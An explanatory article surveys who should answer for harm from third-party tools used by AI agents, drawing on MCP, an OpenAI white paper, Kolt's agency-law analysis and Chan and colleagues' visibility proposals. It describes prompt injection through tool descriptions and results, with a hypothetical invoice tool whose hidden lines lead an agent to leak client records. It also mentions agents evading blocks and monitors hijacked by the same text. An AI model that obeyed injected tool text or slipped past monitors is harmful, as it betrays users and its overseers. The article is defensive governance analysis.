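# Who answers for the third-party tools that AI agents use: proposals from agent-governance researchers

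## How agents use other people's tools, and who is involved

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human supervision. Most recent agents run on a language model, which by itself produces only text. To read a ledger, book a flight or pay a bill, the agent must call a tool, which is an external program or service that supplies information or takes an action. Companies that sell agents write some of these tools, but outside developers write many others and publish them in online catalogues that anyone can use to add them to an agent.

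This makes harm hard to trace to one party. If a tool from a catalogue leaks a company's files, the leak may be partly due to the tool's author, the catalogue, the firm that sold the agent, the firm that trained the model or the customer who added the tool. Since 2023, agent-governance researchers have proposed several ways to decide who should answer for such harm.

### A tool call, step by step

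*Tools* (2026), part of the widely used Model Context Protocol specification, gives the following example of an exchange about the weather in New York.

1. The deployer, meaning the party that builds or operates the agent, connects the agent's software to a server that offers one or more tools.
2. The software asks the server for a list. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary English ("Get current weather information for a location") and the inputs the tool needs, here a city or zip code.
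3. The language model receives this list along with the user's request. It selects the tool whose description fits and writes out a call, which consists of the tool's name and the words "New York".
4. The software sends the call to the server. The server runs the tool and sends back a few lines of text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
5. The software adds those lines to the text the model is working from, and the model produces its next step from the whole. It may answer the user or call another tool.

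A tool's author supplies text to the model through both the tool's description and its results. The results can also include text from someone who has no involvement with the tool or the agent. For example, a tool that reads invoices returns whatever the sender typed in them.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no inherent way to tell instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, mark which passages are data, or run a detector over incoming text, but these methods only add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that an outsider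 can trick into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

The usual safeguard is human oversight. Under the Model Context Protocol, someone should always be able to refuse a tool call, and the application should show the user what it is about to send. In such specifications, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an application can comply with the protocol and still let its agent call tools without asking anyone for approval.

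### The Model Context Protocol and its registries

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for tool calls. A tool that follows it will work with any agent whose software also follows it. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

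A common format also makes a common catalogue possible. In September 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened an official registry, where tool maintainers publish descriptions of their tools. The registry stores no code. Each entry points either to a package in a general software repository or to the address of a server that the tool's author runs, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Marketplaces copy the entries and may add ratings or make their own selection, and agent applications then draw on the marketplaces. A user who adds a tool this way may be relying on a marketplace, the official registry and a code repository, and possibly none of the three has dealt with the tool's author beyond confirming that the author controls an account or a web domain.

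Tools can also change after people install them. Publishers cannot edit the registry entry for a published version and must submit a new one, according to the Model Context Protocol project's FAQ. This rule covers only the entry, so if the entry points to a remote server, the server's author can change what it returns without changing the entry. The NSA warns that after a user approves a server, it can often gain new capabilities or access new data without further approval, and that users often do not learn of the change.

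The agency's paper describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to both a trusted tool for WhatsApp and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent's software into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. The server had provided a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use, so inspecting the tool at installation would not have revealed the problem.

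### The parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, identifies three parties as having the most influence on what an agent does. The model developer trains the model the agent runs on. The deployer, which the paper calls the "system deployer", builds or operates the agent, connects it to tools and offers it to users. The user, a person or organisation, starts the agent and gives it its goals. The compute provider, which runs the hardware, is less directly involved.

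Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, add the tool provider, the party that writes or runs a tool or service that agents call. They note that a deployer can generally see all of its agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only the part that concerns its own service. The deployer could also see all of the agent's inputs, including the text that tools return, but may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy.

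Neither list of roles includes the tool host, meaning the marketplace or registry that lists other people's tools. (The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) uses "host" differently, for the application that runs the agent, opens its connections and enforces consent.) Agents call tools directly, so a registry that only lists tools would normally see none of the traffic, yet it may be the only party besides the tool's author that can act on a bad tool for all of its future users at once.

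One company often fills several of these roles. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that an outside developer builds on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI is the model developer, and it also shares the role of deployer with the app's developer because it runs the infrastructure that connects the model to some of its tools. The paper leaves open how two companies in one role should divide its duties. Anthropic is a model developer, a deployer and a tool host. It trains models, sells agents that run on them, started MCP, and runs its own registry, which its *MCP Subregistry Server* documents.

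### Accountability, liability and the problem of many hands

A party is accountable for a harm if it can be identified and has to answer for the harm, whether or not a court would order it to pay. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The two don't always occur together. For example, the operators of a registry may have to explain publicly why they listed a malicious tool, even if no court would make them pay. A company that has promised by contract to cover its customers' losses owes the money even if it did nothing wrong.

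The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay misses other useful parts of responsibility, including answerability, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum stressed. Liability still matters, and Kolt (2025) writes in *Governing AI Agents* that it aims to compensate people harmed by unsafe agents and to make those who develop and operate agents more careful.

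When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands and described it in government, where many officials contribute to decisions in different ways. Two common answers at the time were to hold those at the top of the hierarchy responsible or to hold the group responsible as a whole. Thompson thought that both distorted the notion of moral responsibility, and that it was better to ask whether each official's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether that official acted knowingly and freely.

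Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisited all four for machine learning. Another barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. Kolt expects AI agents to make that excuse easier, because the people who design and operate an agent can point to its relative autonomy. Kolt also cites research suggesting that companies may strategically bring many hands into AI supply chains, in which case they would be partly to blame for the confusion.

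Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to spend money, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can arguably blame the others. In the worst case, they add, responsibility falls on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the loss.

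### The invoice case

The plane ticket example involves no attacker, and the user could name the airline. A hypothetical case involving a stranger's tool is harder.

A small firm uses an AI agent to keep its books. One company trained the model the agent runs on, and a second built and sells the agent. The firm finds an invoice-reading tool, written by a third party, in a public registry and adds it through a settings menu that the second company provides. The tool works well for some months, until an update goes out from its author's account. After that, the text the tool returns for each invoice includes a few extra lines of instructions that the firm's staff never see. The agent follows these instructions, looks up the firm's client records and sends them to an outside address.

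The tool never had access to the client records. MCP's designers intended to prevent any server from reading an agent's whole conversation or looking into other servers, and that separation holds here. But the agent can reach both the invoices and the records, and the hidden lines exploit the agent's access. At first, the firm cannot tell whether the tool's author wrote those lines or an intruder took over the author's account and added them.

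Several parties could have prevented the leak or cut it short:

| Party | Place in the case | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model | Trained it to resist instructions that arrive in a tool's results |
| Deployer | Built and sells the agent | Required a person's approval before client records leave the firm; held back tool updates until someone had reviewed them |
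| User | The bookkeeping firm | Chosen another tool, or given the agent access to fewer records |
| Tool provider | Wrote the invoice tool | Secured the account that issues updates; checked the text of the update |
| Tool host | The public registry | Examined the tool and its updates; removed the listing and warned users after the first report |
| Compute provider | Runs the hardware | Suspended the agent after a warning, though it would seldom hear of the attack in time |

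Thompson's question about causes hardly narrows this list, since nearly every party contributed something without which the leak would not have happened. The question about knowledge narrows it more. Whoever wrote the hidden lines intended the harm, but that person may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The other parties differ in what they knew, what they could have found out, and how hard it would have been to find out.

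### Four proposals and their authors

Four works on agent governance are relevant to the case. Shavit and colleagues' white paper for OpenAI proposes baseline practices for model developers, deployers and users. Chan and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, the Mila institute in Montréal and several universities, assess ways of finding out where agents are acting and for whom. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues from the same Centre and from universities including Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the Australian National University, calls for shared technical systems outside the agents, much as roads have traffic lights in addition to trained drivers. Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses the law and economics of human agents to argue for dividing liability among those who design, operate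 and use AI agents.

Three of the four papers come from connected groups of researchers. Alan Chan, Kevin Wei, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 paper. Noam Kolt, then at the University of Toronto, co-wrote the 2024 paper, and in the law article he thanks Gillian Hadfield, a senior author of the 2025 paper, for her comments. Agreement among these three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. The OpenAI paper shares no author with them, but OpenAI develops and deploys models, so it has a stake in how much developers and deployers have to answer for.

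## Responsibility on those who build, deploy and use the agent: OpenAI and Kolt

An AI agent can't pay damages or lose a licence, so someone else has to answer for the harm it does. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity can be a person, a corporation or another legal body, but not an AI system alone. They argue that without this accountability, nobody has a strong incentive to prevent the harm.

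"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that society first agree on baseline practices that a prudent model developer, deployer or user would follow. When an agent causes harm, the accountable party would be the one whose departure from the baseline let the harm happen. For example, an agent might buy a plane ticket to Japan instead of cake ingredients. If the baseline required deployers to get the user's approval for large purchases, a deployer whose agent bought the ticket without asking would be at fault. If the agent did ask and the user agreed without reading the request, much of the blame would move to the user.

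If every party followed the baseline and the agent still caused a loss, this method would leave nobody accountable, although the aim is to have at least one accountable party. Shavit and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, other scholars' proposals to make agents legal persons and require insurance for them, which might cover such losses.

It may also be hard to find a responsible human. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that agents sometimes act with no identifiable human bearing responsibility. The law has long treated some nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who can be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood for AI agents is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real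 issue is enforcement. This supports OpenAI's insistence on a human entity, but a rule requiring one is of little use unless someone can trace the agent to that entity.

### The seven practices

Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices as a starting point for the baseline. Deployers have a part in nearly all of them.

Before an agent starts work, the deployer or the user should check that it suits the task. This is difficult because small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a fifty-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. One deployer, building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service, tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. An agent that performs each step reliably can still fail to combine them, so Shavit and colleagues also recommend testing the whole agent in conditions close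 to real use. If a third-party tool changes after the test, the results may no longer apply.

Some actions need a human's approval or should be off limits. The user gives the approval, and the deployer has to supply enough context for the user to understand what they are approving. If requests are frequent, the user may approve them without properly considering them. The model developer, the deployer or the user can also block certain actions, but an agent might get around a block, for example by emailing a person and persuading them to take the blocked action. Deployers should therefore allow contact with the outside world only through channels they monitor, including calls to outside tools.

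Model developers should give agents sensible defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money, and deployers can have agents ask for clarification when a request is unclear. These measures would probably have prevented the plane ticket purchase, but they would help less in the invoice case, where the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

Tools matter most in the practice of making an agent's activity visible to its user. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers show users every detail of an agent's interactions, including the inputs it receives from tool calls, partly so that users can notice a third party trying to manipulate the agent. In the invoice case, the bookkeeping firm's staff could then have seen the extra lines that the tool returned. The deployer should also provide a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent down less than requiring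 approval does, but it suits actions that the user can reverse. Nobody can reverse the disclosure of client records, so a ledger would help to explain that leak but wouldn't prevent it.

Few users will read everything an agent does, so the deployer or the user can set up a second AI system to review the agent's reasoning and actions. If this monitor runs on the same model as the agent, it can double the running cost or more, and competition may push deployers to spend less on monitoring. With tools, there is also a risk that a prompt injection that hijacks the agent will hijack the monitor when the monitor reads the same text, and the harm could then go entirely undetected.

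Another practice is to make agents traceable to their users, for instance through agent identifiers. When the stakes are high, as with private data or payments, a tool provider could require identification before serving an agent, so that it knows a human user can be held accountable. This is the only one of the seven practices that gives tool providers a role, and it protects them from other people's agents, whereas in the invoice case the danger came from the tool.

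Finally, deployers should make sure that a user can stop an agent at any time, either by withdrawing a particular kind of access, such as access to financial credentials, or by shutting it down completely. The user should also be able to stop any other agents that it has started. If the user cannot or will not act, the deployer or the data centre operator could step in. Shavit and colleagues suggest that both could bear some responsibility for significant ongoing harm that they could have stopped. To stop such harm, they would need to know roughly which agents they are running, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

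### What the OpenAI paper leaves open

Shavit and colleagues allow the division of responsibility between model developer, deployer and user to vary with how an agent is used. In their example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the user when that user is a doctor in a hospital, and more on the deployer when a company sells the same kind of agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool. They make no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and many of their open questions are about dividing duties between parties.

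OpenAI's seven practices also do not cover securing agents against hijacking, which OpenAI expects to be a significant challenge requiring new practices. This is a serious omission for third-party tools, whose output can carry an outsider's instructions. Approval requirements and visible tool inputs would give some protection, but a deployer could adopt all seven and still have no specific defence against the attack in the invoice case.

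Society has not agreed on a baseline either. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found only one formal governance framework dedicated to agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. Until agreement is wider, parties to a dispute can argue about what the baseline was as well as who departed from it.

### Kolt's use of agency law

Kolt starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem, which is much older than AI. When one party, the principal, has another party, the agent, act on its behalf, the agent often knows more than the principal and may have different aims. An employer cannot be sure how competent a job candidate is, and may find it hard to judge the new employee's work later. Closer supervision helps, but it costs money and reduces the benefit of delegating. Similarly, a firm that uses an AI agent to keep its books may not know beforehand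 whether the agent can do the work, or afterwards whether it did the work properly.

Common-law courts have developed rules for such relationships, known as agency law. The American Law Institute summarised the US rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). An agent must act within its authority, tell the principal about important facts and act loyally for the principal's benefit. Kolt uses these rules as an "analytic lens" on AI agents and does not examine how the law applies to them directly. According to the Restatement, a computer program cannot at present be a legal agent and is merely an instrument of the person who uses it.

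The rules on delegation come closest to the problem of third-party tools. Under the Restatement, a sub-agent is someone an agent appoints to do part of its work, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. An agent can normally appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes, from the principal's words or actions, that the principal consents, or if it must protect the principal's interests in an emergency and cannot contact the principal. Kolt considers how such rules might apply to AI agents that start other AI agents or hire human workers, and asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. The question applies to the invoice case, where the tool's text reached the agent but not the staff.

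Kolt does not discuss whether an ordinary tool is like a sub-agent. The Restatement also recognises service providers who are nobody's agent, and a tool that only reads invoices resembles one of those. A tool that runs its own AI agent and makes choices for the customer is more like a sub-agent. If the analogy holds, whoever appointed the tool should answer for it. An AI agent cannot answer for a tool, so the responsibility would have to pass to a person or company behind the agent. When an agent picks a tool from a catalogue itself, the deployer that allowed this is the natural candidate. When the user picks the tool, as the bookkeeping firm did, the deployer can argue that it did not appoint the tool. Agency law is therefore a reason to ask who selected the tool, although Kolt doubts that it can offer a comprehensive solution for such chains of delegation.

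Principals traditionally control agents by rewarding good work, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. Kolt thinks that these methods will often work poorly on AI agents:

- AI agents do not by default care about money, so bonuses have little to act on. Many of their failures also come from incompetence, which better incentives would not cure. Programming an agent to value its own money could give it a conflict of interest with its user.
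- People cannot easily monitor agents that work at great speed and scale, and constant supervision defeats the purpose of using them. AI monitors can keep up, but they are susceptible to the same risks as the agents they watch.
- Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter a system that is indifferent to them. Shutting an agent down may be costly if important work depends on it.

If penalties cannot influence the agent, they have to influence the people and companies around it.

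### Who should be liable, when, and by what standard

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, called Kolt's article a "must-read conversation starter" and said that somebody will ultimately have to pay. Kolt asks who should be liable, in what circumstances, and by what standard of care.

Kolt argues against making blame the main criterion for deciding who is liable, because that would invite the excuse that the agent acted on its own. Applying agency law naively could make this worse, since a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warned that operators of AI programs could then avoid liability by failing to control those programs.

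Kolt proposes considering each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. This would depend on what information the party had about the agent (such as safety test results), whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and what technical and financial resources it had.

In the invoice case, this test points most clearly to the deployer, which had several ways to stop the leak and probably has more money than its customer. The bookkeeping firm knew little about the tool, and the tool's author may be unable to pay. Kolt's list of potentially liable parties includes those who design an agent's "many constituent parts", which is broad enough to cover tool authors, though he does not discuss them separately. The test could also extend to registries.

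Kolt does not explain what to do when the party best able to prevent the harm is not the one best able to pay for it. Suppose a hobbyist with no savings wrote the tool, while the model developer is rich but could have done little about this particular attack. Making the developer pay would compensate the firm's clients, but it would also come close to the worst case that Shavit and colleagues warn of. It seems fairer to consider a party's wealth only if that party had some real ability to prevent the harm, even though some victims would then go uncompensated.

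The Restatement makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if the agent had actual authority for it or the principal later ratified it. A principal is also liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests that a comparable rule could apply to those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would be useful in the invoice case, where nobody authorised the agent to send client records to a stranger. A rule based on authority might not make anyone liable there, but a rule about negligent supervision would focus on the deployer's failure to review updates or require approval.

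The Restatement limits this liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that the limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so unpredictable that a company could often claim not to have foreseen it. This objection is weaker for attacks through tools, because the NCSC has published guidance on prompt injection. A deployer can therefore foresee such an attack, even if it cannot foresee which tool will carry it or what the hidden text will contain.

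Under the Restatement, an agent must act with the care, competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills. By analogy, a specialised AI bookkeeping agent should meet a higher standard than a general assistant that keeps books. Kolt warns that well-resourced companies such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialised agents to escape the higher standard, and leave the work to poorer companies whose agents are less safe. One way to weaken this incentive would be to set the standard by the tasks for which a company markets its agent. A company that sold a general assistant to bookkeepers would then have the same duties as one that sold a specialised bookkeeping agent.

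The final version in the *Notre Dame Law Review* (2026) keeps the substance of this liability scheme from the 2025 preprint, along with the discussions of delegation and the limits of agency law. Kolt softened some wording about loyalty. In the preprint he wrote that AI agents fail to act in users' interests "in many instances", but in the final version he wrote that they "might" fail to. He also dropped a reference to a US executive order that could have required AI companies to disclose information about their models.

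### Objections to agency law

Many legal scholars think agency law is the wrong framework for AI, and Kolt cites several of them. Shawn Bayern argues that it needlessly complicates the law's response when algorithms do something unexpected. Simon Chesterman points out that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law stops being useful just when AI systems become most autonomous and hardest to understand.

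Kolt offers a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. This does not rebut Chesterman's view that agency law fails as autonomy increases. A better defence of Kolt's approach is that he borrows ideas from agency law without adopting all of its rules. One of those ideas, negligent selection and supervision, can apply even when an agent has exceeded its authority.

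In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with "shadow principals", whose presence undermines its goals. The name suggests parties other than the user who influence an AI agent. Lee would still adapt the existing tools rather than abandon them. The objection matters for Kolt's approach because a simple model of one user instructing one agent leaves out companies that also influence what the agent does. Kolt's liability test partly avoids the problem because it depends on what each party could have prevented, not on whether that party was formally a principal.

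Causation can also be hard to prove. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says tort law, the law of civil wrongs, traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and harm, which is hard to show when an agent does something nobody programmed or anticipated. That description overstates the role of intent, since a person can be liable for negligence without intending any harm. But the bookkeeping firm's clients would still have to show that better supervision would have stopped the leak, and for that they would need to know what the tool returned and what the agent did next. Kolt notes that visibility into AI agents is especially important for establishing causation.

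## Tool providers as checkpoints and shared infrastructure: Chan and co-authors

Other companies hold any records that could prove the cause of the leak. The deployer may have kept the text that the invoice tool returned, and the tool provider may have kept a record of each call, but possibly neither kept anything. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues assess three ways of producing such information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They do not call for immediate adoption, because they want more research on whether the measures are feasible and what harm they might do, especially to privacy.

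### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions. The simplest kind shows that an AI agent is involved, and a more specific one shows which agent it is and who is behind it. The deployer adds the label, with the model developer's help, in a form that suits the output. For a tool call, a short header in the request is enough. The tool provider sees the identifier when it receives the call, and a regulator or the other party to a transaction might see it too.

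An identifier can also lead to an "agent card", a file of background information. The card might describe the underlying system (test results, earlier incidents), the particular agent (its goal, its permissions, the tools it can access) and the people and companies involved, including the user. If a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, it can use the identifier on the transactions to find the card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. After the first report of a bad invoice tool, a deployer could also search its cards for every other agent listed as connected to that tool, though Chan and colleagues do not discuss this use.

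Real-time monitoring, which resembles the automated monitor proposed in OpenAI's paper, uses software to flag or block suspicious activity as it happens. Deployers and tool providers can each run it on the traffic they see. It does not require anyone to store records, which matters to customers with confidential data. But because the software must act immediately, it works best with clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use or a ban on sending out sensitive information. A deployer with such a rule might have stopped the client records from leaving the firm. The invoice tool's provider could not have, because the records never passed through its service.

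Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs, which investigators can use after an incident. According to Chan and colleagues, a deployer's logs may be better for understanding how a tool affects an agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs may show more about the effects of the tool itself. In the invoice case, the deployer's log would contain the hidden lines, followed by the search of the client records and the message to the outside address. That sequence would be strong evidence that the hidden lines caused the agent's actions. The tool provider's log could show when the returned text changed and which other customers received it, but it would be of little use if the provider was the attacker.

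Some deployers promise business customers not to keep logs. Google's version, at the time of the paper, allowed it to keep them for 72 hours. A firm with such a contract that noticed a leak after a week would probably find the best evidence gone.

### Access on conditions

All three measures are easiest to apply when a deployer runs the agent. But users can download a model and run an agent themselves, or build one from several companies' systems so that no single company sees the whole agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute and tool providers could require the measures in these cases.

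A compute provider can notice a very large deployment of agents by how much hardware it uses, and could then ask the customer to prove that the agents have identifiers or keep logs. A small firm's bookkeeping agent would not use enough hardware to stand out.

Tool providers can set conditions for agents of any size. Chan and colleagues mention banks only briefly, but a hypothetical payment shows how such a condition could work. A company runs its own agent on a rented server and tells it to pay a supplier $40,000. The agent's software sends the request to the bank with the company's login details, which show whose account it is but not whether an agent is acting or what that agent is allowed to do. The bank's system looks for an identifier from an issuer the bank trusts, finds none and refuses the payment. The company must either move to a deployer the bank trusts or get an identifier for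 its own agent. When the agent tries again, the bank checks that the identifier is genuine and that it confirms the agent's permission to make payments. The bank then pays the supplier and stores the identifier with the transaction so it can trace the payment if someone disputes it.

This protects the bank from anonymous agents, but much less from a known agent that has been hijacked to follow a stranger's instructions, because that agent would still present its valid identifier.

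A few months later, in *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) recommended a milder rule. Services could limit how many requests they accept from agents without IDs, but should still let those agents in. The researchers suggested trying this first where agents can do the most damage, such as in financial transactions or contact with people. This rule suits a search engine better than a bank, since one fraudulent payment can do serious harm even if the agent's requests are limited.

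### Objections to conditional access

Agents can avoid the checkpoint by using a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues reply that tool providers could use tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software, or require proof of human identity for risky actions. They acknowledge that agents might forge or steal identity documents. They also expect many users to prefer the official interface because it is more convenient, but this does not address users who want to hide.

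Privacy is a harder problem because if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, information about agents is almost the same as information about their users. A handful of compute providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Chan and colleagues propose collecting more data on riskier activities and giving each party only as much detail as it needs. For example, a regulator might see only totals unless it could show a compelling need for a particular user's records.

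Conditional access could also give too much power to approved deployers. If useful tools turned away everyone else's agents, users would have to accept those deployers' terms, which might include excessive logging, or agents that work badly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues offer four ways to reduce this danger:

- Standards could be voluntary at first, so that people learn where identifiers are useful before any law requires them.
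- A non-profit body could give out identifiers free of charge. The model is Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automatic certificates to websites and helped to make secure connections common.
- Only high-risk tools might require identifiers, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Rules could also cover businesses and leave personal use alone.
- Instead of refusing service, the law could count compliance in a user's favour when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed similar protection for companies that follow best practice.

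Voluntary standards will not reach malicious users, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to actively support visibility standards, including identifiers that show which developer is accountable. Free website certificates have a different weakness, because they confirm who controls a domain, and a criminal can control one. Similarly, an agent identifier that anyone can get automatically would keep small users from being shut out but give a bank little information about how the agent behaves.

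The liability proposal fits well with OpenAI's idea of baseline practices, because it gives users a reason to comply without barring them from any tool. However, it covers only users who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues propose no matching incentive for tool providers.

### Agent infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that are designed to mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their environments. Its three functions are to attribute actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties, to shape agents' interactions, and to detect and remedy harmful actions.

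Attribution begins with identity binding, in which someone confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when necessary, as internet providers can share customer details in a criminal investigation. Besides the user, the link could identify an insurer or a manager who has taken on some responsibility for the agent. Chan and colleagues do not think identity binding suits every use of agents, because less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Identity binding also would not have shown who wrote the tool's hidden lines, which was the main unknown in the invoice case.

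Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about an agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent can access, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. A company could then refuse to share data with an agent that can access tools the company does not trust, which would give tool providers an indirect reason to earn trust. But some properties are impossible or extremely difficult to verify, and a claim about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated as the agent runs.

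An agent ID puts such information in one place. Chan and colleagues describe it as a container for an identifier (a unique string of characters) and attributes (any useful facts about the agent). The ID belongs to one instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session with one user, because two instances of the same system can behave differently if an attacker has hijacked one. In the simplest design, the first part of the identifier names the system and the second names the instance. The ID might link to documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or that it created.

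Before relying on an ID, a tool provider has to rule out three attacks. Encrypted connections protect against someone altering the ID in transit, and digital signatures protect against someone forging an ID and attributing it to a trusted issuer. Existing standards for binding a digital record to a piece of content could help with the third attack, in which someone attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. These measures don't show that the issuer is honest or that the information in the ID is accurate. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model.

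IDs would be most useful when one agent causes trouble in several places. Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums and overload search services. Each service can cancel the agent's access key, but that doesn't protect the others. If they all report the same ID, the deployer can see that one agent is responsible and shut it down.

Chan and colleagues also imagine a trusted third party that reads an agent's history while it is running, looks for prompt injections and adds a certificate to the agent's ID if it finds none. This check could have caught the invoice attack before the agent dealt with anyone else. But the third party would have to see the whole history, which in this case would include the firm's accounts.

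### Channels, reports and rollbacks

An agent channel separates agents' traffic from other traffic to a digital service. Chan and colleagues cite MCP as one effort to build protocols for such channels. If malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, a service could close its agent channel without affecting its human customers. A channel also removes some ways to hide prompt injections, such as changes to a web page that people cannot see, but an attacker can still put instructions in ordinary text, as with the invoice tool's hidden lines, which came through MCP.

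Chan and colleagues warn that insecure infrastructure is hard to replace once everyone depends on it, a warning that applies equally to MCP. Their example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Any network can announce a route without proving that the route is valid. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took the site down worldwide, and networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol.

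Incident reporting would let people and agents report harmful events, including some that a deployer cannot see because they happen on other companies' systems. Operators would need to filter out false reports, which agents could produce in large numbers. Chan and colleagues have misbehaving agents in mind, but the same system could accept reports about tools. An agent's monitor that detected hidden instructions in an invoice could alert the tool's other users. Somebody would also have to act on the alert, and Chan and colleagues found no existing AI reporting scheme that commits a government or industry to respond.

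Rollbacks void or undo an agent's actions, much as banks reverse fraudulent card payments. They work for payments and database changes but not for physical harm. Chan and colleagues suggest that rollbacks might also address the theft of sensitive information. That seems too hopeful for a leak like the one in the invoice case.

Rollbacks also create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. If a firm can always reverse its agent's payments, it has less reason to supervise the agent, and the developer has less reason to build in good oversight. The cost then falls on whoever operates the rollback system. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting this through insurance terms. For instance, a firm that had to pay the first $500 of every reversal would still have a reason to check large payments before they went out.

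### Certification that misled: the TRUSTe case

Certificates can do harm if people trust them too much. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with sites that did not. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads to look for spam and spyware. By this measure, 50 of 924 certified sites (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of 528,457 uncertified sites (2.5%). The difference persisted when Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity and compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

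A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman's counts give about 0.17% on the left and 0.38% on the right, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a seal that is easy to get attracts sites that could not win trust otherwise. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own assessments and was paid by the sites it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

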